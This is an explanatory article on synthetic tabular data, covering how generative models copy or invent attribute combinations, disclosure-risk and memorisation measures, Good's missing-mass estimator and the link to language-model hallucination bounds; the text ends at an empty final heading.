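# Copied and invented attribute combinations in the output of generative models

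## Records, attribute combinations and generative models

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a statistical model fitted to real records. When the real records describe people, each artificial record also has attributes such as a sex, an age, an occupation and perhaps a diagnosis. Its combination of values may match that of only one person in the real data, and the record may then expose that person. Or the combination may match nobody in the data, so that the record describes either a kind of person the data happened to miss or a kind who cannot exist. Both problems arise where few or no people in the dataset share the same values.

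The statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic data in 1993 as a way to publish data about individuals without publishing their actual answers. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) reserve the term for data from a model estimated on real individual-level records. If the model is based only on summary statistics and expert knowledge, they call the data simulated. This distinction is useful because a model fitted to individual records can carry details of those individuals into its output. They note that some models can copy a real dataset exactly.

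### What synthetic records are for

One use is data sharing. A hospital or ministry may hold records that researchers would like to analyse but that privacy law and its own promises prevent it from sharing. In Britain, researchers often have to take formal training, submit a project application and work in a controlled environment to use such data. Jackson, Mitra and colleagues (2021) call this procedure necessary but time-consuming in *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data*. A synthetic version can go to more people sooner. *Longitudinal Education Outcomes synthetic data* (Crawford, 2026) describes a cautious example, an artificial version of a British dataset that links people's school, college and university records to tax and benefit records. It keeps some properties of single variables, such as averages and the share of missing values, so that researchers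 can judge whether the real data would suit their project and start writing code before they have access.

More ambitious synthetic data releases also try to preserve the relationships between variables, and the privacy risk rises with the amount of detail they preserve. In *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) call it a common misconception that synthetic data are inherently private.

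The other main use is to simulate a population. Transport planners, for instance, run activity-based models, which simulate the daily activities and travel of each inhabitant of a region. They need a full list of inhabitants with their attributes but have only a survey, which typically covers one to five per cent of the population, according to *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026). So they fit a model to the survey and draw a whole population from the model. *SynPop-DE* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, does this on a national scale, with 40 million artificial German households and their housing, income and spending.

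A hospital that releases data worries most that a real patient will appear in the output, while a planner wants the output to include people who were not in the survey, as long as they could exist.

### Records, cells and singletons

A record is one row of data, usually describing one person, and its columns are attributes. The full set of values in a record is its combination. One can also speak of a combination on a stated subset of the attributes, say sex and occupation alone. If every attribute has a fixed list of categories, it is possible to write out every combination that the lists allow, and each of these is a cell. Some cells contain many records, most contain none. A combination that exactly one training record has is a singleton. (Papers on statistical disclosure control, the discipline of publishing data without exposing people, call it a "unique".)

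A file of ten patients can illustrate all of this. It has four attributes: sex, age band (0–14, 15–64, 65+), occupation (none, clerk, pilot) and diagnosis (none, asthma, diabetes).

| Sex | Age band | Occupation | Diagnosis | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 15–64 | clerk | none | 3 |
| M | 15–64 | clerk | asthma | 2 |
| M | 0–14 | none | asthma | 2 |
| F | 65+ | none | diabetes | 1 |
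| M | 15–64 | pilot | none | 1 |
| F | 65+ | pilot | diabetes | 1 |

The categories allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 cells. The ten patients fill six, and three of those six are singletons. Some of the 48 empty cells, such as female clerks with asthma, are sampling zeros, which a bigger file would soon fill. Others, such as pilots under fifteen, are structural zeros, which should be empty in any file.

A singleton in the file may share the same combination of attributes with people outside it. Only one of these ten patients is a healthy male pilot of working age, but there are plenty of others in the world. Disclosure researchers therefore distinguish people who are unique in a sample from people who are unique in the population. As Jackson and colleagues point out, this distinction is less clear for administrative databases, which are often closer to a census than to a sample but rarely cover a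 well-defined population.

The numbers of filled cells and singletons also depend on the columns. With only sex and age band, the ten patients fill four of six cells, and there are no singletons. Adding occupation splits two of the four groups, so the patients fill six of 18 cells and three of them are alone. Adding diagnosis splits no more groups but triples the number of cells to 54. An extra attribute can split a group but never merge two, so a record that is alone in its cell stays alone however many columns one adds. Finer categories can also split groups. With exact dates of birth instead of age bands, all ten patients would probably be singletons.

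### Why most combinations are rare

The number of cells is the product of the category counts. For p attributes with l₁, l₂, …, lₚ categories, it is

K = l₁ × l₂ × … × lₚ.

The number of possible attribute combinations grows much faster than any dataset. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions give 2³³ combinations, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

Real tables reach this point with far fewer columns. Jackson and colleagues used a substitute for the English School Census, which the Office for National Statistics had built from public sources because access to the real census is so restricted. It has five attributes: 326 areas, 20 ethnic categories, 4 codes for sex, 19 ages and 7 language categories. That makes 3,468,640 cells for 8,190,870 pupils, or more than two pupils per cell if they were spread evenly. In fact, most combinations are rare, although most pupils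 have a common one. Just over 90% of the cells are empty, and 119,917 contain a single pupil, which is more than a third of the occupied cells. The 2% of cells with eleven or more pupils account for about 91% of all pupils.

A survey catches the common attribute combinations and misses the rest. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) pooled three rounds of a South Korean travel survey and treated the 1,066,319 people in it as a full population. The 13 attributes allow nearly 200 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the data. Kim and Bansal then took a 5% sample, which contained only 11.7% of the combinations that occur, though these covered 56.4% of the full population. These figures imply that a combination in the sample belongs to about twenty people on average in the full data, compared with about two for a combination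 the sample missed.

Using fewer attributes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Abbasi and colleagues used seven attributes, with 27,720 possible combinations, from a Montreal survey of 162,588 people. A 1% sample contained 14.7% of the combinations present in the full survey, and these covered 78.2% of its people. The problem is worse with more demanding tables. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) used a Danish travel survey whose complete dataset had 67 variables. Four attributes alone (municipality of origin, municipality of destination, income and labour-market sector) allow over four million combinations, and there were 30,349 training records.

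Under such conditions, counting records cannot show how common a combination is. The count is nearly always zero, and where it is one, the true frequency may be several times higher or lower than the count suggests. Any statement about these combinations has to rely on assumptions that carry over information from combinations with higher counts.

### Fitting a model and drawing from it

A generative model supplies those assumptions. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) formally describes the standard set-up, in which the training records are independent draws from an unknown joint distribution over all the columns. That distribution assigns a probability to every cell. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters until its own distribution is close to the unknown one, judging by the training records. Generating means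 drawing any number of rows from the fitted distribution.

How close is close enough? One can always write the probability of a row as a chain, in which each attribute depends on those before it:

p(sex, age, occupation, diagnosis) = p(sex) × p(age | sex) × p(occupation | sex, age) × p(diagnosis | sex, age, occupation).

Suppose a model calculates every factor directly from the ten patients. Half of them are women, two of the five women are over 65, one of those two is a pilot, and she has diabetes. The probability of her combination is 5/10 × 2/5 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/10, which is her share of the file, and any combination that no patient has gets a probability of zero. A model that matches the training data perfectly can therefore only generate combinations that are already in it. A model has to simplify to generate new combinations, and the families of generators differ mainly in how they simplify.

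Resampling draws training records at random without any simplification, putting each one back before the next draw, often with weights that match the totals to a census. As Garrido and colleagues object, the result only copies real people and can never include a new combination. With the Korean sample above, no choice of weights could represent the other 43.6% of the population.

Decision-tree generators build a row column by column. For each column, an algorithm splits the training records into groups according to their values in other columns, so that records in the same group have similar values in that column. The generator finds the group that fits the unfinished row and draws the next value from the training records in that group. This is the default method in synthpop, a package for the statistical language R.

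A Bayesian network also uses conditional probabilities, but it fixes in advance which columns each column depends on. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) defines it as a graph with one node per column and a probability distribution for each column given its "parents", the columns whose arrows point to it. The generator draws values for a column's parents before drawing a value for the column itself. One well-known version, PrivBayes, adds random noise to these probabilities to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

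Suppose the simplified model of the ten patients makes diagnosis depend on occupation alone, because a tree stopped splitting there or the network has no other arrow into diagnosis. The file has two pilots, one without a diagnosis and one with diabetes, so every artificial pilot has an even chance of either. About half of the artificial male pilots of working age will then have diabetes, a possible combination that no patient in the file has. If diagnosis also depends on age, each pilot is alone in a group again, and the model can only repeat that pilot's diagnosis.

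The remaining families use neural networks, which are flexible functions with many adjustable weights. The simplification is harder to see in these models because it is spread over those weights.

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns a record into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns a draw from that distribution back into a record. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping the distributions spread out. After training, one generates a new record by drawing random numbers and passing them through the decoder alone. TVAE is the usual version for tables.

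Generative adversarial networks also have two networks, but train them against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a row, and the discriminator receives both real and artificial rows and estimates whether each is real. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling the two apart, and the generator gets better at producing rows that pass for real. The generator never receives training records directly, only feedback from the discriminator. CTGAN, a common version for tables, evens out how often different categories come up during training, so rarer categories come up more often than they do in the data.

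Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real rows in small steps and fitting a network to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly to produce a row. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, explain how TabDDPM adapts this to tables, with one kind of noise for numbers and another for categories. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) applies diffusion to the synthetic populations that planners use.

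Language models treat a row as text. The method GReaT turns each training record into a sentence such as "sex is F, age band is 65+, occupation is pilot, diagnosis is diabetes" and trains an existing language model further on these sentences. The model then writes new sentences one fragment of text at a time, and a program converts them back into rows. Its earlier training gives the model some general knowledge, for example about pilots, that the other generators lack. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to generate artificial people from a small travel survey. But the basic method doesn't restrict the text to the permitted categories. Cormode and colleagues note that language models are prone to producing invalid values. In the patient table, for example, an occupation of "astronaut" would lie outside all 54 cells. SynLM, a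 similar method, prevents this by allowing only text that can still end in a valid value at each step.

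## What counts as a copied combination and what counts as an invented one

Garrido and colleagues classify combinations with three nested sets. The largest contains every combination that the categories allow, which in the ten-patient example means all 54 cells. Within it lies the set of combinations that people in the population have, and within that the set that the sample contains:

sample ⊆ population ⊆ all combinations.

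Sampling zeros are combinations that occur in the population but not in the sample, and structural zeros occur in neither. Discussing copying also requires separating singletons, which appear in only one record of the sample, from combinations that several records share. If a model outputs a healthy female clerk of working age, the row matches three patients equally well and does not identify any one of them.

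| Output | Training records with it | Does it exist in the population? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, 65+, pilot, diabetes | 1 | yes | singleton, either copied or coincidental |
| F, 15–64, pilot, none | 0 | yes | invented, sampling zero |
| M, 0–14, pilot, asthma | 0 | no | invented, structural zero |

A search of the training file can show that a combination is invented, but not whether it is impossible, because every combination missing from the file has a count of zero. Judging impossibility takes knowledge of the world. Similarity to real records isn't a reliable test either. The healthy female pilot differs from a real patient only in sex, and the impossible boy pilot differs from two real patients only in occupation. Kim and Bansal hypothesize that sampling zeros tend to lie closer to the sample than structural zeros do, but they acknowledge that some real combinations lie further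 away than impossible ones.

### Copying as a causal claim

The search also finds one patient who is a female pilot over 65 with diabetes, but this doesn't show that the model produced the combination because of her record. Copying means that the model would have produced the combination less often, or never, without her record.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation in this way for models that predict labels: it is the effect that a training example has on the model's prediction for that same example. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to text, to separate the memorisation of rare, private information from that of common phrases. For generative models, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, turned it into a score for each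 training record xᵢ in a dataset D:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ).

P is the probability that the trained model assigns to the record, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of zero means removing the record from the training data doesn't change P. A score of 10 means P is about 22,000 times as high when the record is in the training data.

A larger hospital file shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose it has 10,000 records, 400 of them of women over 65. Eighty of these women have diabetes, five are pilots, and exactly one is a pilot with diabetes. One model simply counts full combinations, so it gives hers a probability of 1 in 10,000. Another model assumes that occupation and diagnosis are unrelated among women over 65, and gives her combination a probability of

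400/10,000 × 5/400 × 80/400 = 1/10,000.

Both models will produce her combination about once in 10,000 rows, so nobody could use that output to tell them apart. But when both models are fitted again without her record, the first gives her combination a probability of zero, and the second gives it 399/9,999 × 4/399 × 79/399, or about 0.8 in 10,000. The first model is therefore copying her record, while the second model's matches are mostly coincidental, since it would have produced the combination nearly as often without her.

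A copied combination is a generated singleton whose appearance depends on that one record being in the training data. A coincidental match is a generated singleton that the model would have produced about as often without the record. In the example, roughly a fifth of the second model's matches depend on the woman's record, and there is no way to tell which fifth. Because the definitions compare rates, any cut-off for "about as often" is a judgement. Van den Burg and Williams set no universal threshold and warn that scores from different datasets are not necessarily comparable.

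Another difficulty is that any particular model was trained either with a record or without it, so only one side of the comparison can be observed. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes the two sides as potential outcomes, the standard statistical framework for causal effects. The outcomes are the model's performance on the record after training with it and after training without it. Retraining without the record also changes other things, such as the random starting weights, unless they are held fixed. Averaging over many runs removes this noise, but the result then describes a training procedure, while a hospital about to publish a file wants to know about the one model that generated it.

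### How often matches are coincidental

The closest large-scale experiments to this comparison concern text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and looked for passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

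Most of that 40% came from near-duplicates and fragments that the first deletion had missed, not from coincidence. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the passages, the share fell to about 1%. Other completions followed from simple patterns, such as counting. The same problem can arise in a table if a patient has two rows, for two hospital stays. Deleting one row leaves much of the information in the other, so the match will look coincidental even though the model has copied the patient. Testing whether a model has copied a person therefore requires removing all of that person's rows.

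Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, test for memorisation without retraining the model. They compare how likely the model is to produce a continuation after its original opening with how likely it is to produce the same continuation after openings drawn at random from the training data. For example, "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but the name is common enough to be likely after other openings too. By this criterion, in the largest models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised were merely common. The figure was still around 40% in a collection of sequences that each occur only once in the training data.

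Their criterion is a substitute for the causal comparison. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model for 50 passages and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures, so the measures may well disagree on individual passages. The percentages don't carry over to tables, because a row with four categorical values is much easier to match by chance than a passage of 50 tokens, while a row with 60 attributes may be harder. Still, the result for sequences that occur once is a good reason not to treat every generated singleton as a copy. For the same reason, a count of replicated uniques, the combinations that are unique in both the original and the synthetic data, needs a chance baseline.

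### Partial copies

Suppose a model trained on the ten patients outputs a female pilot over 65 with asthma. No patient has this combination, so it is invented. But it matches exactly one patient, the pilot with diabetes, on sex, age band and occupation. A neighbour might recognise her and wrongly conclude that she has asthma. Exact matching on all four attributes would miss this partial match. Checks on generated images have a similar weakness. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to make a test that measures distance pixel by pixel miss the copy.

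The remedy is to state which attributes the claim concerns. The output's combination of all four attributes is invented, but three of them together match a singleton. For those three, one can compare models trained with and without the woman's record.

An output can also copy part of a record and take the rest from elsewhere. The model in which diagnosis depends only on occupation does this when it outputs a male pilot of working age with diabetes. The full combination is invented, but the pair "pilot, diabetes" is copied from the female pilot's record. Without her record, the only pilot in the file would be the healthy man, and the model would never give a pilot diabetes. An invented row can therefore still reveal something about a real patient.

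*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no choice of attributes helps. In it, 1,000 people each answer 40 yes-or-no questions at random. A mechanism groups the questions into 20 pairs and publishes a row for each person, showing only whether the two answers in each pair were the same. Anyone who already has a person's 40 answers can check whether they fit a published row. A random set of answers has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, about one in a thousand, of fitting any of the rows, so a fit is strong evidence that the person took part. Yet the rows leave each separate answer as uncertain as before, and nobody can use them to guess noticeably more than half of any person's answers.

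The published rows depend on every record, but a definition based on attribute combinations would find no copies. Kaplan and colleagues consider it open to interpretation whether this dependence is memorisation. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) conclude that there may be no single definition that covers every kind of reconstruction. The narrower definition, based on attribute combinations, suits synthetic records because they have the same columns as the originals and people read them as descriptions of individuals, but it doesn't cover everything that a release can reveal.

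### Unique in the sample or in the population

A model can copy a patient's combination of attributes without revealing much about him. Suppose a file contains only one healthy male pilot of working age. If a model that counts full combinations outputs that combination, it has copied it, because the model would not produce it without his record. But so many men outside the file share the combination that someone who finds the row learns almost nothing about any one of them.

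If f is the number of people with a combination in the sample and F the number in the population, this man has f = 1 and a large F. *A smoothing model for sample disclosure risk estimation* (2007) singles out f = F = 1 as the case of particular risk. Since F is usually unknown, one has to estimate it. If a combination has probability p, and people fall into cells independently, a singleton in a sample of n people from a population of N is also unique in the population with probability

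(1 − p)^(N−n),

as *Evaluation of per-record identification risk and swappability of records* explains. This is the chance that none of the people outside the sample share the combination. In a population of a million, a combination with a probability of one in a thousand is practically certain to have other holders. For a probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 37% if the sample is small. So even when one would expect a single holder in the whole population, a singleton in the sample probably has a double somewhere.

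A match with a person who is not unique can still be correct by luck. If two other people share the combination, the chance is one in three. Averaging over the possible numbers of holders gives a formula from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, which one can simplify to

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (Np).

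They applied their method to William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts whose medical records the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had identified from his ZIP code, date of birth and gender. They estimated a 58% chance that he was unique on these three attributes and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

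For a whole file, Skinner and Elliot, in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, propose the probability θ that a unique match between a record and a person is correct. *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (2014) gives their estimate as

θ = πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂),

where π is the share of the population in the sample, n₁ the number of singletons and n₂ the number of combinations that exactly two records have. Pairs matter because a pair would have looked like a singleton if the sample had missed one of the two people. A file with many pairs therefore probably has many singletons with a double outside the file. The school file that Jackson and colleagues used has 51,412 pairs and 119,917 singletons. If it were a random 10% sample of some larger population, about 11% of unique matches would be correct. If it were a 50% sample, the figure would be 54%. With very few singletons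 and pairs, the estimate often comes out as an unrealistic 0 or 1.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) calls sample uniqueness "often a strong predictor of population uniqueness". That is true of detailed records, because any one combination of many attributes is very rare. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In a table with four coarse attributes, uniqueness in the sample is a much weaker predictor of uniqueness in the population.

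Cohen and colleagues include rarity in the definition of reconstruction. Under their criterion, Narcissus resiliency, an attacker who claims to have reconstructed a record succeeds only if the claim fits the actual dataset much more often than it would fit a fresh dataset from the same source. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of images in which every large dataset includes the Mona Lisa, so producing the Mona Lisa proves nothing about the dataset used. A combination with an expected count of one would appear in about 63% of fresh samples, so finding it is weak evidence of reconstruction. A combination that belongs to a single person in the population would appear in only 1% of fresh samples if each sample covers 1% of the people. Comparing outputs with and without a record in the training data ignores this difference, because it measures only whether the output depends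 on the record.

The opposite case is an invented combination that fits a real person outside the data. There are plenty of healthy female pilots of working age, and the model cannot have copied any of them, because the data included none of their records. Such a row is a success for a transport planner. But if only one such woman lives near the hospital, the release can harm her even though the data contained no information about her, because her neighbours may wrongly conclude that she was a patient there.

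### Impossible or only unlikely

Some structural zeros follow from the meaning of the attributes or from firm rules, as in Jackson and colleagues' example of a three-year-old at secondary school. Others are assumptions made for convenience. Garrido and colleagues mention that a modeller may assume that children under 15 have no income, but concede that such combinations may be better described as very unlikely. Under that assumption, the model must exclude child actors with earnings, even though they exist.

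Most tables have too many cells for anyone to judge each one, so researchers use proxies. Garrido and colleagues divided their travel survey into parts and counted a generated combination as a sampling zero if it was absent from the training records but present in the test records. If it was absent from both, they counted it as a structural zero. With only 14,054 test records, they must have counted many ordinary combinations as structural zeros. Kim and Bansal object that the training and test sets are too similar to represent a sample and its population.

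The pooled Korean survey they use to represent the population is a much better approximation, but it has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its respondents make up about 2% of South Korea's roughly 50 million inhabitants. A combination that only 20 people in the country have would probably be missing from the pool, and would be wrongly counted as impossible if a model generated it. Precision, the share of generated records whose combination exists in the population, therefore tends to be too low. Jackson and colleagues went to the other extreme and treated none of the 3,134,980 empty cells in their school data as structural zeros.

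The word "population" is also ambiguous. A small town may have no female pilot with asthma, although one could move there tomorrow. If the population means the town's present inhabitants, this combination is outside the population set, and Garrido and colleagues' scheme classifies it as a structural zero. If it means the probability distribution from which the inhabitants were drawn, the combination is a sampling zero. A planner who wants to simulate the town as it might be in twenty years needs the second meaning.

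### How more detail changes the class

Whether an output counts as copied or invented also depends on how finely the columns divide people. Suppose the hospital knows its patients' exact ages. The three healthy female clerks are 31, 38 and 52, the healthy male pilot is 47, and the pilot with diabetes is 71. A model generates ages in years, and an analyst can compare its output with the file either in years or after recoding the ages into the three bands.

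| Output | Class with age bands | Class with age in years |
|---|---|---|
| F, 38, clerk, none | repeated combination | singleton |
| F, 45, clerk, none | repeated combination | invented, sampling zero |
| F, 68, pilot, diabetes | singleton | invented, sampling zero |
| M, 15, pilot, none | singleton | invented, structural zero |

The model and its output are the same in both columns. The 15–64 age band hides that the last row describes a 15-year-old boy, and the 65+ band makes a 68-year-old woman look like the 71-year-old patient.

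Adding detail can turn a matched combination into an invented one, but not the reverse. Two rows that agree on age in years also agree on age band, so a combination that is invented with bands stays invented with years. More detail therefore can't increase the number of exact matches, but the number of matched singletons can rise or fall, because some repeated combinations become singletons while some singletons stop matching. An analyst who compares enough columns may find hardly any exact copies in an output that closely follows real people on most of those columns.

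More detail also makes singletons more dangerous, since fewer people in the population share them. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the example of a voter list with two genders, five ZIP codes and birth dates over a hundred years, which allow 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 US census to estimate the share of people who are unique on gender, ZIP code and birth date. The share was 0.2% with only the year of birth, 4.2% with the month and year, and 63.3% with the full date. An earlier study by Sweeney had put the last figure at 87% for 1990, and Golle could not explain the difference. Replacing ZIP codes with counties, which are mostly much larger, reduced his figure for the full date to 14.8%.

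## What combinations seen once reveal about combinations never seen

A generator that imitates a population has to output some combinations that its training file lacks. How often it should do so depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next record drawn from the population has a combination not yet seen. We can estimate the missing mass well from the number of singletons, the combinations that appear exactly once in the file.

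### Good's estimator

The statistician I. J. Good published the estimator in 1953. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, credit the idea to Alan Turing. One can derive it by removing a record. Suppose a file has n records, drawn independently from the population, and f₁ of them are singletons. Take out one record at random and treat it as a newcomer to the other n − 1. Its combination is new to them only if it was a singleton in the full file, which has probability f₁/n. Since all the records are independent draws, the next person from the population should be new to the file about as often:

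missing mass ≈ f₁/n.

A combination with probability p appears exactly once in n records with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all combinations gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 records. So the estimator f₁/n equals, on average, the missing mass for a file one record shorter.

The same trick gives the total probability of the observed singletons. The removed record matches exactly one of the others if its combination had two records in the full file. If f₂ combinations have two records each, they contain 2f₂ records, so

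total probability of the observed singletons ≈ 2f₂/n.

Suppose a file has 1,000 records, with 200 singletons and 60 pairs. The missing mass is about 200/1,000, or 20%, and the singletons' total probability is about 120/1,000, or 12%. The remaining 68% or so belongs to combinations that appear in the file at least twice. A faithful generator, one whose distribution matches the population's, would output the three groups in these proportions. A resampler would output them in the file's proportions, which are 0%, 20% and 80%.

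| Generator | Unseen combinations | Observed singletons | Combinations seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Resampler | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Faithful, but with unseen combinations removed | 0% | 15% | 85% |

The singletons make up 20% of the file but only 12% of the population because the sample selected them. Many combinations are so rare that a sample of 1,000 will probably miss them, and the ones that it happens to catch look more common than they are. On average, a singleton here has a frequency of 0.6 per 1,000 people, not 1 per 1,000. (The long-tail theory of memorisation starts from the same uncertainty about how common a singleton really is.)

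These figures also show how many matches to expect without copying. About 120 of every 1,000 rows from the faithful generator would match a training singleton by coincidence. So 120 matches are not evidence of copying, but they don't rule it out, because a generator might copy some singletons and rarely produce others.

### Why avoiding unseen combinations distorts the rest

A generator's probabilities must add up to one. If it gives no probability to unseen combinations, their 20% has to go to observed ones, and at least some of these will appear more often than they do in the population. The designer can influence which combinations are overproduced but can't prevent overproduction entirely.

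The last row of the table shows the result of discarding every unseen combination from the faithful generator's output and redrawing until there are enough rows. All the other shares grow by a quarter. Singletons rise to 15% of the output, which is above their share of the population but below their share of the training file. An analyst who checks the output only against the training file would conclude that the generator underproduces rare combinations, when it actually overproduces those in the training file and omits all the others.

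The size of this distortion depends on the columns. In the school file from the first section, 119,917 of 8,190,870 pupils are singletons. If those pupils were a random sample of a larger population, the missing mass would be only 1.5%. In the Korean travel sample, 53,316 people had about 31,000 combinations, and about 46% of the people outside the sample had a combination not found in it. By Good's estimator, roughly 24,000 of the 31,000 combinations should be singletons. A faithful generator fitted to that sample would have to invent nearly half of its rows. In a file so detailed that every record is a singleton, the estimates are 100% for unseen combinations and 0% for observed ones, so a faithful generator would almost never repeat a training record.

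### How far to trust the estimate

If the counts in different cells vary independently, the standard error of f₁/n is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 1.8 percentage points in the example. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much wider. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that with probability at least 1 − γ the estimate is within

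1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass. For 95% confidence this gives 16 percentage points with 1,000 records and half a point with a million.

Very small files give poor estimates. The ten patients include three singletons and two pairs, so the formulas put the missing mass at 30% and the singletons' total probability at 40%. But they also give a probability of zero to the healthy female clerks, the most common group, because no combination has exactly four records.

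For this estimate, having independent records matters more than having many. If a hospital file has two identical rows for each patient, one for each of two stays, it contains no singletons, and the estimated missing mass is zero even if every new patient would have a new combination. Deleting duplicate rows causes the opposite error, because every remaining combination is then a singleton and the estimate is 100%. One should therefore count each person once, before removing any duplicate combinations.

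A full list of a town's inhabitants contains every combination found among them, even if many appear only once. In this case, f₁/n, the share of inhabitants whose combination is unique, estimates the chance that a newcomer from the same underlying distribution would have a combination not on the list.

### The theorem about calibrated language models

Good's estimator predicts how often new combinations will appear, but not whether a generator can tell the real ones from the false. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied this problem for language models, which often produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't come across such a fact can't work it out.

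The model world has a large, finite set of plausible statements, some true and some false. The training data are n independent draws from a distribution p over the true statements. Each document states at most one fact, and none contains an error. The argument depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that false statements far outnumber true ones, by a factor of at least eˢ. The second, regularity, is that, given the training data, all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under p.

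Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ f₁/n − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model outputs a false statement, and f₁/n is Good's estimate of the missing mass. The last term allows for the error in that estimate. The second-to-last term is small if true statements are rare among plausible ones.

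A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability z, the average true probability is also z. Miscalibration is the distance between the model's distribution and a second distribution, which is made by grouping the statements by the probability the model gives them and spreading each group's total true probability evenly over its members. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each statement.

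The resampler shows how this term works. It gives unseen combinations 20 points too little, singletons 8 points too much and repeated combinations 12 points too much. If it doesn't underproduce any of the repeated groups, half the sum of these differences is 20 points, which exactly cancels the missing mass. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any false output from a resampler, which is correct because a resampler makes no errors.

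With a million records, a fifth of which appear only once, and 10,000 false statements for each true one, a perfectly calibrated model must, with 95% confidence, hallucinate at least 18.9% of the time. With 1,000 records, this lower bound falls to about 2%, because the allowance for sampling error alone is 17 percentage points.

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they really have. Grouping them with observed statements could hide some of this probability, but there are far too few observed statements to hide much. The model must then spread that probability over the unseen statements without any information about which are true. Nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the probability goes to false ones.

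Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can hardly be improved, by constructing a calibrated model that reaches it. With probability f₁/n, their model outputs a random unseen statement. Otherwise it picks one of the observed statements, each with equal probability. Although every faithful generator is calibrated, this model is calibrated and can be far from faithful, so calibration alone is not enough to judge synthetic records. Suppose the file of 1,000 people contains 400 different combinations, of which 200 are singletons. The model would output singletons 40% of the time, twice as often as the resampler and more than three times as often as they occur in the population. It is still calibrated, because it gives all 400 combinations the same probability, and that probability is right on average.

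### Testing the relationship on structured records

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data much like tables. Their film data had six attributes (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). They drew 10,000 training records at a time and varied how often records repeated, which changed the share of singletons. They used a bigram model, a chain-shaped version of the Bayesian networks described earlier, which generates each value based only on the one before it.

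As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false films in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the prediction, but the slope is half what the leading term of the bound would give for a calibrated model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration rose too.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased the miscalibration. In one set of experiments, they gave extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records, which in some cases halved the rate of false output. They also trained language models on artificial biographies with seven attributes. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training reduced false output by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition reduced false output by 8–10% when it came early in training but increased it when it came late.

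This remedy is risky for synthetic records. It reduces false output by making the model more confident about some training examples, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may then output those examples too often. They suggest that repeating only singletons would work even better. With patient data, that would mean deliberately overproducing the records most likely to expose someone.

### Leaving the answer blank

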